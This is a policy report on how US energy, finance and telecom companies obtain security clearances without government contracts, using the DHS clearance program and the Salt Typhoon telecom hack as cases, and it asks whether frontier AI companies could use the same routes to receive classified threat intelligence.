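# Security clearances for energy, finance and telecom companies as precedents for AI companies

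## What a clearance is, and why companies outside defense sought them

A security clearance is a decision by the United States government to trust a person with classified information up to a stated level. About five million Americans had one in 2018, according to *Sharing Classified Cyber Threat Information With the Private Sector* (2018), a Council on Foreign Relations brief. People traditionally get one by working for the government or for a company that does classified work under a government contract. Federal agencies also clear some executives and security staff at electric utilities, banks and telecom carriers that have no such contract, so that officials can tell them what the government knows about foreign state hackers and other threats to their systems. Some analysts now want the government to share threat intelligence with frontier AI companies as well (those that train the most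 capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google).

### Levels, compartments, and the letters L and Q

An official may classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it and the official can describe the damage its release could do to national security. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets three levels of classification according to how severe that damage could be. The Department of Energy has its own names for the clearances that correspond to these levels.

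| Level | What release could do to national security | Matching Energy Department clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Damage | L |
| Secret | Serious damage | L |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage | Q |

An official in significant doubt about which classification level applies has to choose the lower one. The subjects officials may classify include intelligence sources and methods, and infrastructure vulnerabilities that bear on national security. Both come up when an agency wants to warn a power company.

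The letters Q and L date from the early nuclear program. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a separate category, Restricted Data, for information about nuclear weapons and related technology, and the 1954 act that replaced it kept the category. According to ClearanceJobs' *The FOIA Process Demystified* (2023), lawmakers never reconciled the Department of Energy's terms with the "Secret" and "Top Secret" used elsewhere, and officials eventually aligned the background investigations instead. Agencies must now accept each other's clearances at the same level, so a Q holder can move to a job that requires Top Secret without a new investigation. The levels do not match exactly, because Restricted Data at the Secret level requires a Q while ordinary Secret information requires only an L, according to the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* page. The letters matter to utilities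 because they deal with the Department of Energy, but holding a Q gives a utility executive no special claim to weapons data.

Some Top Secret information also requires approval beyond a Top Secret clearance. Intelligence agencies divide reports that could expose a source or a collection method into compartments, and approve people for each compartment separately. This material is called sensitive compartmented information, or SCI, and people read it in a SCIF, a room built and accredited for the purpose. Special access programs work similarly. Under Obama's order, only a few senior officials may create one, and they must keep the number of people with access reasonably small. Unless a statute requires the program, they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules would not protect it. The owner of compartmented information can add its own conditions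 for access. Common ones, according to the Department of Energy, are a polygraph examination and a rule against foreign-born relatives.

Compartments matter a good deal for companies facing state hackers because much of what the government knows about these hackers comes from intercepting their communications and breaking into their computers. Agencies guard such sources most closely. A bank's security chief with a Secret clearance may therefore be able to attend a briefing but not read the report it is based on.

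### Four conditions for reading anything

Access to classified information requires a clearance, a need to know, a signed nondisclosure agreement and an approved place to read it. Obama's order lists the first three together as conditions a person must meet, and the fourth follows from its safeguarding rules.

To get a clearance, a person fills in a long questionnaire and goes through a background investigation. Officials then weigh what the investigators found, good and bad, against national guidelines on matters such as drug use and money trouble. The agency that puts the person forward, called the sponsor, need not be the one that grants the clearance. Under the older rules, the government reinvestigated people with Top Secret or Q clearances at least every five years and people with Secret or L clearances at least every ten. It has been replacing these periodic reinvestigations with continuous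 checks of criminal and other records.

Officials apply a separate test, need to know, to each piece of information. A cleared security chief at a bank may need to read about a group that is breaking into payment systems, but not about submarines. The government tightened this test after Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden leaked large amounts of classified material. Before that, according to the Council on Foreign Relations brief, the standard had been a "need to share".

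People who sign the nondisclosure agreement may not share the information with anyone who does not meet the same conditions, including colleagues. Everyone who gets access also receives training on the criminal, civil and administrative penalties for a leak.

Nobody may take classified information off official premises without authorization, and an official who shares it outside the executive branch must ensure that it gets equivalent protection there. Ordinary offices and laptops don't qualify, so a company either has its own approved room, which is expensive, or sends its people to someone else's. At a March 2026 meeting of the government's industrial security advisory committee, NISPPAC (2026), a speaker described a pilot program that lets small defense contractors and universities use a provider's classified systems so they don't have to build their own cleared facilities.

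### How a contractor gets in, and why a utility could not

A defense contractor meets these conditions together, starting with a contract. The company needs a facility clearance, which is a decision that the company itself, rather than any individual in it, may have access to classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Entity Vetting, Facility Clearances & FOCI* page describes the clearance as a status for organizations that provide goods or services to the government.

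A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a government contracting agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it, which they may do once the company needs to see classified information to bid for a contract or take part in one. The responsible agency then checks that the company exists under United States law, has its premises in the country or its territories, and has a record of lawful business dealings. The company's senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of its insider threat program must all obtain and keep clearances.

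The company must also pass a foreign ownership review. The U.S. Army's *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence (FOCI)* guidance defines a company as under foreign influence if a foreign interest has the direct or indirect power to decide matters in a way that may lead to unauthorized access to classified information or harm the company's classified work. The power counts even if the foreign interest has never used it. Such a company can still qualify if the government judges the influence tolerable, sometimes after the parties sign a special security agreement to contain it.

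Even then, the company may not keep classified papers on site until the agency has separately approved its arrangements for protecting them. Employees may not see any classified material until both they and the company have been cleared. The agency can end the facility clearance when the company no longer needs access.

The contractor rules give nobody a reason to sponsor a regional electric utility or a bank that has no classified contract, however badly it may need to know who is inside its network. Even a sponsor would not remove every obstacle. According to the Council on Foreign Relations brief, foreign investors own many critical infrastructure companies, and many chief executives are unwilling to go through the background check. The Defense Department also runs a classified network, DIBNET-S, over which cleared contractors receive intelligence about threats to their companies, and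 in 2018 banks and utilities had nothing like it. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security began its Private Sector Clearance Program, which partly gets around the contract requirement by clearing individuals without one.

### Who speaks for an industry

Such programs developed within a larger system for protecting critical infrastructure, the government's term for systems such as power, banking and communications whose failure would seriously harm the country. Presidential directives divide critical infrastructure into 16 sectors. Each has a sector agency, the federal department responsible for working with companies in that sector. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists the Department of Energy for utilities, the Treasury for banks and the Department of Homeland Security for telecom carriers.

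Companies and trade associations in a sector deal jointly with the government on security through a sector coordinating council. The electricity council includes utility chief executives, and the American Public Power Association's *Grid Security Issue Brief* calls it the "principal liaison" between the industry and the federal government. An information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, does more of the daily work. It runs an operations center, holds exercises and passes threat information among its members. The national association of ISACs had 24 members in July 2025.

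In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the legal framework that had let councils and agencies talk confidentially since 2006. The councils can still meet without it, but companies may say less. The Congressional Research Service cites press reports from early 2026 that the department was finishing plans for a replacement.

### What the companies wanted to know

State hackers attack private networks because private companies run much of what a country depends on. North Korea, for instance, has organized ransomware campaigns against hospitals and other critical infrastructure, according to the National Governors Association's *States' Role in Addressing Foreign Threats in U.S. Critical Energy Infrastructure Sectors*. A utility under attack sees only what reaches its own machines. The National Security Agency can collect intelligence that no company can lawfully collect for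 itself. It intercepts foreign communications and breaks into adversaries' computers to learn what they intend, which servers they work from and how their tools operate.

Agencies had trouble sharing this classified information with companies. They could declassify it, but that took time and risked showing the hackers how they had been found. Hackers who learn that the government knows their servers will switch to new ones, and may work out which of their channels has been leaking. The alternative was to brief people in person, but only the few at each company who held clearances. To companies, the obvious remedy was to get more of their employees cleared.

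In *Critical Access*, Jenny Menna argued that sharing information at classified levels is essential. She traced the clearance programs to growing threats from nation-states and found gaps and inconsistencies among the programs. Menna was then an executive at U.S. Bank and had earlier held senior posts at the Department of Homeland Security, so she had seen the programs from both industry and government, though her industry stood to gain from wider access.

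"Essential" may be too strong. The Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Private Sector Clearance Program* (2018) states that the "vast majority" of what the department shares with companies is unclassified, though the small classified remainder could still hold the most useful facts. The Council on Foreign Relations brief reports a more serious complaint, that companies often found the government intelligence they received irrelevant. Agencies had mostly been watching the groups that attack the government and the military, which may not be the ones that attack banks and utilities. It is therefore unclear whether a utility could use the government's secrets about foreign hackers, and a clearance doesn't change what the agencies collect.

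### AI companies in a similar position

Foreign intelligence services now target frontier AI companies too, and a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, has the model. In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*. AI companies have responded by hiring. Anthropic took on 33 people for counterintelligence work in roughly the first ten months of 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, described OpenAI recruiting from the same field. These recruits bring training and judgment, but they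 are not allowed to take classified information with them when they leave government, and what they remember goes out of date. Rebecca Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argued that knowledge of how hostile actors try to acquire and use dangerous AI capabilities will stay "locked behind highly classified walls", and pointed to three policy institutes that want better channels for sharing intelligence or risk information between the government and AI developers. Like a utility, an AI company wants to know who is attacking it, but it also has reason to ask who is trying to use its product to build a biological weapon. Hersman found no established way for government and industry to share information about biological risks.

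### The argument from precedent

The argument is that utilities, banks and telecom carriers were given access to classified information although they weren't defense contractors, that this access helped them, and that frontier AI companies should therefore have it too. This argument rests on four premises.

1. The government held threat information that these companies needed and could not get in unclassified form. If a declassified summary would have served them just as well, the remedy is faster declassification, and nobody at the company needs a clearance.

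2. Cleared access led them to defend themselves better. Clearances and briefings are easy to count, but the premise calls for something harder to find: cases in which a person heard something classified and the company then hunted for an intruder, changed a setting or spent money that it would otherwise have kept.

3. Clearances reached the right people in time. A chief executive can approve a budget but will not be reading network logs, and the analyst who does read them gains nothing from a clearance that arrives after the attack.

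4. AI companies resemble these companies in whatever made the programs work. Being a target of foreign spies is only one point of likeness. If the electricity program worked because one department was responsible for the industry and its chief executives already met as a council, then an AI program would need some equivalent of both.

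## Clearances for companies without a government contract

A company with no classified contract cannot get a facility clearance, but a federal agency can sponsor one of its employees for a personal security clearance. Utilities, banks and telecom carriers all rely on this arrangement. The government vets the employee but usually not the company, so there is no need for a contract or a foreign ownership review. The company usually gets no right to keep classified documents, but a few of its employees may read or hear classified information elsewhere.

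The Private Sector Clearance Program at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is the most general route, because it is open to every critical infrastructure sector. DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs the program, which recent official papers call the State, Local, Tribal and Private Sector Clearance Program. The Energy Department also sponsors utility staff, and the Treasury nominates people at banks.

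### One security manager's way through the program

Suppose a security manager named Karen Dobbs works for an electric utility in Ohio. A DHS adviser tells her that a foreign group has been breaking into utilities like hers, and that the details are classified Secret. The steps that follow come from DHS documents dated 2011 to 2023, and the department may have changed some of them since.

Dobbs can't apply for a clearance herself; a federal employee has to nominate her. According to the Department of Homeland Security's 2018 privacy assessment, the nominator could be an official at a sector agency, one of the department's liaisons to an industry, or one of its protective security advisors.

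She must also meet the program's criteria. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Critical Infrastructure Private Sector Clearance Program* (2011) limited sponsorship to sector leaders, owners and operators or senior managers with the authority to make changes, and subject matter experts. CISA's *Revision of a Currently Approved Information Collection* (2022) described a somewhat looser test. A nominee must either belong to a sector coordinating council or association, or have a job protecting infrastructure and a need to know. Dobbs qualifies through her job.

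The nominator then fills in DHS Form 9014, which asks for the nominee's name, employer, job title and sector, whether she is a U.S. citizen, what level of clearance she needs and why. DHS estimated in its 2023 *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions* that this takes ten minutes. The form does not ask for the nominee's Social Security number or her date and place of birth, so that the program collects these only from people who pass the first screening. In 2018 an assistant secretary had to approve each nomination, but by 2023 the head of the nominator's division could.

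If CISA's security office accepts the nomination, a specialist contacts Dobbs for the missing details and opens an account for her in the government's online system. There she completes Standard Form 86, the long questionnaire for national security positions. She also sends in fingerprints, a release that lets the government obtain her credit report, and signed pages certifying that her answers are true. Knowingly giving a false answer on the form is a crime.

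The department's personnel security staff, who are separate from the program, run initial checks, such as an FBI fingerprint check. They may then give Dobbs an interim clearance. Investigators outside the department (in 2011 they worked for the Office of Personnel Management) do the full background investigation and send the file to the personnel security staff, who decide whether to grant the clearance. The program's staff never see the file and learn only the result. If they deny it, Dobbs gets a letter explaining how she can contest the decision, and the program keeps only her name, her sector and the date.

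If she is approved, she signs the nondisclosure agreement and takes security training every year. The program keeps her on a roster and confirms her clearance to the hosts before she attends a classified briefing.

The utility has no approved room, so Dobbs has to travel to one for the briefing, for example in a federal building, and she cannot bring any documents back. At a small utility there may be nobody else she is allowed to tell. If she takes a job at another utility, a federal official has to file Form 9014 again to record the change of company.

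### What each legal text added

DHS began the program in 2006, and the first rule written for it was Executive Order 13549, which President Obama signed in August 2010. As DHS quotes it, the order set up a single program to "safeguard and govern access to" classified information that the federal government shares with states, localities, tribes and the private sector. The Secretary of Homeland Security manages that program for the whole government. The order brought clearances without a contract, which had rested on one department's practice, under government-wide rules.

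In Executive Order 13636, issued in 2013, President Obama told the Secretary of Homeland Security to expedite clearances for appropriate staff of critical infrastructure owners and operators. The Secretary was to give priority to companies where a cyberattack could reasonably cause catastrophic harm to a region or the country. The order did not create a new kind of clearance.

Congress acted in December 2014. The provision, now section 662 of title 6, appears in the U.S. Code under the title *Clearances* and is one sentence long. The Secretary "shall make available the process of application for security clearances" to appropriate representatives of four groups:

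- sector coordinating councils
- information sharing and analysis organizations, a class of bodies that includes the ISACs
- owners and operators of critical infrastructure
- "any other person that the Secretary determines appropriate"

The word "shall" required the department to run a program that it had previously run by choice. The department only has to let people apply, though, and the government may still turn down any applicant. The sentence also refers to the process under Executive Order 13549 "or any successor Executive Order", so the president can rewrite the procedure.

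Executive Order 13691, signed in 2015, dealt with classified information about cyberattacks in particular. Obama designated the department's cyber watch center, then called the National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center, as a "critical infrastructure protection program" and required DHS to manage the sharing of classified cyber information under that label. This drew the department into the system that governs defense contractors. A later revision of the contractor rules, ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program*, added DHS to the short list of agencies that oversee how companies protect classified information. (ISOO is the office at the National Archives that supervises classification across the government.)

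The last text is *DHS CCIPP* (2020), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations (32 CFR 117.22) published in December 2020. CCIPP stands for the Classified Critical Infrastructure Protection Program, which grew out of the 2015 order. A cleared contractor normally employs a facility security officer (FSO), who makes sure the company follows the rules for classified information. Under 117.22, DHS itself "assumes security responsibilities similar to those of an FSO", and the company must cooperate with DHS security officials. A utility therefore doesn't have to pay for a cleared specialist to oversee a handful of other cleared people.

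The rule covers sharing under the 2015 order "for the purpose of furthering cybersecurity information sharing", which is narrower than the full scope of the Private Sector Clearance Program, and it does not let a company store classified material. The two programs are hard to separate in practice, because nominees to both use Form 9014 and CISA lists 117.22 among the criteria nominees must meet.

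### How many people have clearances this way

There appears to be no current public count of the people who hold clearances through the program. The published figures are estimates of yearly nominations. CISA expected 660 a year until November 2022, when it cut the estimate to 550, citing recent program data. It used 550 again in its 2023 filing.

The number of newly cleared people is probably below 550, because officials use the same form for reinvestigations, changes of employer and upgrades, and some nominees presumably fail or drop out. At that rate, the program probably has thousands of clearance holders, not tens of thousands, a very small share of the millions of Americans who have clearances.

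The 2018 privacy assessment describes nomination for a Secret clearance. DHS's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2022) also covers Top Secret clearances. CISA and the sector agencies undertook to make sure that each sector coordinating council, whose members lead their industry's dealings with the government, had enough members with Secret clearances and enough with Top Secret clearances and access to compartmented intelligence. A chair who did not want the higher clearance had to designate someone who held one and could make decisions in the chair's place. The program therefore handled some Top Secret nominations by 2022, but none of these documents gives a breakdown by level.

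A 2015 law on cyber threat information requires the inspectors general of seven agencies to account for the clearances the government authorized for sharing threat indicators and defensive measures with the private sector. The Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* covers 2023 and 2024. This accounting would not give the size of the DHS program, because it covers clearances for only that purpose and spans several agencies.

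Staffing may be the best guide to the program's scale. In the 2023 filing, DHS put the program's staff at one and a half full-time positions, at a cost of $301,584 a year. That is less than six hours of staff time for each of the 550 nominees. Investigators and personnel security staff do most of the work on a clearance, so this staffing level isn't unreasonable, but it leaves little time to chase late paperwork or check whether the right people at a company are applying.

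### The cuts of 2025 and what replaced the councils' framework

CyberMaterial reports that the Trump administration purged staff at CISA during 2025, and that budget cuts and departures reduced the support agencies could give companies. There seems to be no public account of what happened to the clearance staff, but their office is so small that losing one person would have been serious. Cuts elsewhere in CISA may matter just as much, because the advisers and liaisons who deal with companies also nominate them for clearances.

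The sector coordinating councils operated under a legal framework called the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, or CIPAC, which DHS ended in 2025. CISA's archived page *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC)* attributes the termination to an executive order that February and a notice of March 12. CIPAC's main legal use was to exempt joint meetings from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally opens such meetings to the public. Its charter also included the commitment to keep enough people with clearances on each council.

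Ending CIPAC did not revoke anybody's clearance, since the clearance program has its own statute and orders. Dobbs could still go to a briefing if an agency invited her, but the companies lost a protected setting in which to answer. Industry representatives told the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive that their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive issues with the government, according to Smart Cities Dive. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reports that many operators were left without the threat intelligence and support they had come to expect from the government. Much of this testimony comes from people who wanted the framework back, and it is about information sharing in general, so it doesn't show how many classified briefings stopped.

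In February 2026 JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T and Berkshire Hathaway Energy formed the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure on their own, bringing together finance, telecom and energy companies. Its biggest goal is to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis, according to *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026). An alliance like this can share warnings, but it can't grant security clearances.

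DHS published its replacement for CIPAC on July 1, 2026. The new framework has the name Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. Like CIPAC, it exempts its meetings from the open-meeting law. It differs in several other ways:

| | CIPAC | ANCHOR-CI |
|---|---|---|
| Types of council | Sector and cross-sector | Sector, cross-sector, industry and regional |
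| Who chooses the companies on a sector council | Mostly the council itself | CISA approves members and can add its own |
| Liability protection for companies that share information | Yes, according to Smart Cities Dive | No |
| Cleared members on each council | An undertaking in the 2022 charter | Not settled in the founding notice |

The new framework runs for two years at a time, and DHS can renew it. According to Smart Cities Dive, Errol Weiss, the security chief of the health sector's ISAC, said the government still has to deal with the legal exposure that stops companies from sharing information about sensitive incidents. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, by a former CISA official who now runs a group promoting cooperation between sectors, notes that the notice omits much of the procedural detail in the old charter. She expects that detail to appear in later bylaws, which may or may not restore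 the commitment on clearances.

The State, Local, Tribal, and Private Sector Policy Advisory Committee (SLTPS-PAC), which brings together federal officials and outside members to advise on the clearance program, has survived but has been short of members. Its minutes from July 2024 record that eight of its twelve outside seats were open (SLTPS-PAC, 2024). The president renewed the committee by executive order in late 2025, but the chairman was still raising the lack of members in the January 2026 minutes (SLTPS-PAC, *Minutes for the 29th Meeting*, 2026). The committee met again in July 2026.

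In late 2026 the law, the form and the advisory committee are in place, but the councils that used to supply many of the nominees are starting again under new rules. CISA is also choosing its partners more selectively. It has picked about 100 vital companies for talks on hardening their systems, according to Starks (2026), in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*. The government could use such a list to prioritize clearances, much as Executive Order 13636 intended for the most critical infrastructure, but the stated purpose of the talks is to improve the companies' security.

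### Whether an AI company could use the program now

Section 662 probably already allows people at AI companies to apply for clearances without a classified contract or new legislation. The statute covers an AI company that owns critical infrastructure in the same way it covers a utility. If the company owns none, the Secretary of Homeland Security can decide that its security chief is an "appropriate" person to apply.

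The harder part is getting a nomination under the statute. The Energy Department's job includes knowing which people at which utilities should hear a warning. AI has no sector of its own among the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, so no sector agency has that job for AI companies. CISA could nominate people itself, but its October 2026 strategic plan mentions AI only briefly, according to *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026).

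ANCHOR-CI might help. HSToday lists data center operators and "advanced technology firms" among the businesses that never fit naturally into the old structure, and these could join the new industry councils. A seat on a council would put an AI company in regular contact with officials who can nominate its staff. That might not settle the legal question, since section 662 names *sector* coordinating councils and Congress wrote it long before industry councils existed, but the Secretary could still use the final clause.

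CISA also requires a nominee to have a "CISA mission", which for private companies has meant protecting infrastructure. A manager who defends large data centers against foreign hackers fits that purpose fairly well, and someone who guards model weights on the same machines fits nearly as well. A biologist who looks for users trying to build a biological weapon fits badly, because that work protects the public from the company's product and the threat information may have nothing to do with computer intrusions. The Secretary's discretion under section 662 is broad enough to cover the biologist, but 32 CFR 117.22 is limited to cybersecurity, so DHS could not rely on that rule to take over the security officer's duties for intelligence about biological weapons.

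An AI company that completed this process would be in the same position as Dobbs's utility. One or two of its staff could travel to a government room and read what an agency chose to show them, probably at the Secret level. The engineers who would have to act on a warning still couldn't read it unless someone had nominated them too.

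## Telecom carriers: industry staff inside a government watch center

In 1984, two decades before DHS began clearing people at other companies, large telecom carriers began stationing employees in a government watch center. This was a closer arrangement than occasional visits to a government room. Employees with clearances could hear a classified warning and act on it through their companies' networks. Despite this arrangement, several carriers learned in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had been inside their networks, in some cases for more than a year.

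### A center for restoring telephone lines

The federal government depends on commercial networks for much of its communication, including in a crisis. After its communications proved inadequate during the Cuban Missile Crisis, it created the National Communications System in 1963 to coordinate them across agencies, according to an official history from the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC).

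For many years the government could turn to one company, AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone system. In 1982 AT&T agreed to a breakup. The breakup left the government without a single point of contact for setting up and restoring critical lines, according to the National Communications System's *Guide to Understanding the National Coordinating Center for Telecommunications* (2001).

President Reagan created NSTAC that September. His order allowed the president to appoint up to 30 members to represent parts of the telecom industry (White House, 1982). The seats traditionally went to chief executives. The committee's first recommendation led to the National Coordinating Center for Telecommunications, which opened on January 3, 1984, with staff from both government and industry. The center was responsible for restoring the government's essential lines after a disaster or an attack.

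The government let the carriers into the center because it needed their help, and only later used the center to warn them about hackers.

### How co-location works

In this arrangement, called co-location, cleared company employees sit beside officials and can act on a warning through their own company's network. In March 2001 seven companies, including AT&T, Verizon and WorldCom, had resident representatives who worked at the center regularly. Eight other organizations, including Sprint and Cisco, had nonresident representatives who came in periodically and during emergencies. The Departments of Defense, Justice and State also had residents there.

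Suppose an agency learns from a classified source that hackers can break into a certain model of telephone switch. An official tells AT&T's representative, who has a clearance and works a few desks away. She can't tell AT&T's technicians about the source, but she can call the company's operations center and ask it to inspect those switches the same day. Karen Dobbs, the utility manager in Ohio, would first have to get an invitation and travel to a briefing. Banks share a classified suite with the Treasury, which is closer to the carriers' arrangement.

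A representative's authority inside her company matters as much as her clearance. According to the guide, industry representatives needed "ready access to the authority to make decisions" and to direct company resources. Most were coordinators who knew whom to call and relied on specialists at their companies for the technical work.

The government paid part of the cost of running the center, and the companies voluntarily paid part of the cost of taking part. The guide doesn't specify who paid the representatives' salaries, but presumably their employers did. The government's budget limited how many members the center could take.

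The center's manager supervised its daily work and reported to the leadership of the National Communications System, which was then under the Secretary of Defense. Company representatives worked within that structure, but their authority to commit company resources came from their companies. The carriers were careful to protect that independence. When the government and NSTAC later set up a forum on hacking, industry members recommended dropping its planned role in responding to emergencies because that role implied some authority over how companies ran their networks.

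### The information exchanges and what members could take home

That forum grew out of a 1990 request from the National Security Council for advice on protecting critical networks from hackers. It consisted of two linked groups called Network Security Information Exchanges, one for agencies and one for NSTAC companies. The groups first met jointly in June 1991 and then about every two months. By 2001 the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI were members.

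| | National Coordinating Center | Information exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Restoring service, later also warning | Learning from intrusions and weaknesses |
| Timing | During an emergency | Mostly afterwards |
| Typical representative | A coordinator | A technical security specialist |
| Clearance | Needed for classified material | Secret, for every representative |

Members of the exchanges attached one of three labels to what they told each other:

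- N-1: only other representatives may know.
- N-2: a representative may also tell colleagues who need to know.
- N-3: members may share it outside their organizations.

Most discussion took place at the N-2 level. If Sprint's representative described how an intruder had got in, Verizon's representative could usually tell the Verizon engineers who ran similar equipment. The center had a similar system, in which each company's sharing agreement set out who could see the information the company contributed. Neither system let anyone take classified information back to their company, because the government's own rules still applied to it.

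The exchanges began with ten companies because NSTAC wanted members to trust one another. They expanded in the 1990s without apparent harm, though representatives still worried that the model would fail with a much larger group. Among government agencies, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) at first refused to sign the nondisclosure agreement, and the Department of Energy never signed it.

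There is little evidence that these arrangements improved defense. The guide reports that during the Melissa and "I Love You" virus outbreaks, officials turned to the companies to confirm what was happening and discuss remedies, so in those cases the government was learning from industry. The office that ran the center wrote the guide and had good reason to advertise successes, yet the guide's chapters on the value of the two bodies include no case in which a classified warning led a carrier to find an intruder.

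### The move to Homeland Security

The center gradually began to cover hacking. In 1998 it ran a 120-day trial of reporting on cyber events, and in January 2000 the government recognized it as the telecom industry's ISAC. NSTAC's twentieth-anniversary history records that the National Communications System then moved into the new Department of Homeland Security, and the center moved with it. By March 2010, 53 companies and 24 agencies relied on the center, according to an NSTAC fact sheet.

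CISA also came to run the advisory committee's meetings. By then the committee had members from Microsoft, Intel and Lockheed Martin as well as the carriers. The carriers had a presidential committee, a joint center and a forum on intrusions before the DHS clearance program existed.

### Salt Typhoon: which carriers, and for how long

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that American officials link to China's Ministry of State Security. In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal revealed the group's campaign against American carriers. The newspaper's later reconstruction, reprinted by To Vima as *How Chinese Hackers Graduated From Clumsy Corporate Thieves to Military Weapons*, draws on about 50 interviews and names seven carriers: AT&T, Verizon, Lumen, T-Mobile, Charter, Consolidated Communications and Windstream. The White House counted nine that December but did not name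 them. In August 2025 the FBI said the group had targeted more than 200 American companies, including some that aren't carriers, according to SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign has targeted 200 US* (2025).

Estimates of when the campaign began vary. The Journal dated the attacks on carriers to mid-2023 or earlier. A senior official said in December 2024 that the operation had been going on for "upwards of two years", according to Axios' *At least 8 U.S. telcos compromised in Chinese hack, White House says* (2024). American and allied agencies later traced related activity worldwide to at least 2021, as Doyle (2025) reported.

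The hackers obtained call records for more than a million users, many of them in and around Washington. They also recorded some calls of senior officials and of Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. They took from Verizon and AT&T a list of people the government was wiretapping under court orders. The list could have shown China which of its spies the FBI had identified. Investigators found that the hackers had been inside one company's wiretap system for about six months and the other's for about 18 months.

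The hackers got in largely through weaknesses that the carriers could have fixed, including known flaws in network equipment that the carriers had not patched. In one case they took over an administrator account that controlled more than 100,000 routers and had no multifactor authentication, a second login check. A person familiar with the matter told the Journal that this happened at AT&T, which declined to comment.

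### Who found it, and who told whom

Microsoft's researchers seem to have given the carriers their first real clue that they had been hacked. The researchers noticed that traffic from sites the hackers used led back to the networks of Verizon, AT&T and others, and they told both the companies and the government. Officials said the carriers might otherwise still have been unaware of the hack, according to *Emerging details of Chinese hack leave US officials increasingly concerned*, a New York Times report reprinted in West Hawaii Today.

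CISA director Jen Easterly said in January 2025 that her staff had already seen Salt Typhoon on federal networks but had treated it as a separate campaign under another name. Those findings, along with tips from industry, let law enforcement obtain copies of servers that the hackers were renting. Officials could then see how far the campaign had spread and notify the victims, according to CyberScoop's *CISA director says threat hunters spotted Salt Typhoon on federal networks*.

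A senior FBI official told reporters that the bureau began investigating in late spring 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That summer, officials told several carriers that the hackers were in their networks. The hackers were still inside both companies' wiretap systems in October.

T-Mobile, by contrast, said it had noticed suspicious behavior on its routers and removed the attackers before they reached any customer data, Fortune (2024) reported. It was also the first carrier to publish signs of the intrusion that others could look for, according to Insurance Journal (2024). But The New York Times reported that T-Mobile's chief executive had at first doubted that the company had been compromised.

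### The classified briefings

In the fall of 2023, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, held a secret White House meeting with telecom and technology executives, including some from the carriers. He told them that Chinese hackers could shut down dozens of ports, power grids and other targets. He was describing Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against critical infrastructure that was separate from the one against the carriers, and he wanted the companies' help in removing the hackers. According to the Journal's reconstruction, nobody at the meeting, including Sullivan, knew that Chinese hackers were already inside the carriers' networks.

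NSTAC met on November 14, 2024, when the Salt Typhoon campaign was public knowledge. Members from AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Lumen attended. The minutes, NSTAC's *President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee Member Meeting* (2025), do not mention Salt Typhoon. They record updates on cloud security, on encryption that can withstand quantum computers and on a security label for consumer devices. Members may still have discussed the campaign in private, since the meeting was open to the public and reporters were listening. But the omission suggests that the response was not taking shape in the committee's formal meetings.

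Eight days later Sullivan called telecom executives to the Situation Room to "share intelligence", according to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Executives* (2024). The chief executives of Verizon and AT&T came, and T-Mobile sent its top cybersecurity official. By early December, a government group was meeting daily to investigate and to help the carriers. KVIA reported that all senators were due to receive a classified briefing on December 4.

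The government gave carriers guides to the hackers' techniques and how to spot them, and one company used them to discover that it was the ninth victim, according to The Record's *US adds 9th telecom company to list of known Salt Typhoon targets*. This is a rare documented case of government information leading a carrier to an intruder. But the discovery came months after the investigation began, and the published accounts don't describe the guides as classified.

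### Was there a warning to act on?

The carriers' access did not protect them, either because the government had no warning to give, because its warning never reached them, or because they did not do enough after being warned.

The evidence suggests that the government had no warning to give about the Salt Typhoon campaign before 2024. Sullivan did not know about it in the fall of 2023. A senior official with long experience in intelligence told the New York Times that "we didn't see this one coming". The law bars American spy agencies from monitoring communications facilities on American soil, so Microsoft and the carriers were better placed than the NSA to notice the hackers. Hackers had used a similar technique against companies in Taiwan, but officials said that operation was too different from Salt Typhoon's to serve as a clear warning.

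There is less evidence of a warning that did not get through. CISA's early sighting on federal networks is the best candidate, since carrier staff working alongside its analysts might have recognized something that the analysts did not. Easterly did not say when the sighting happened, and there seems to be no public account of whether anyone at the National Coordinating Center heard about it.

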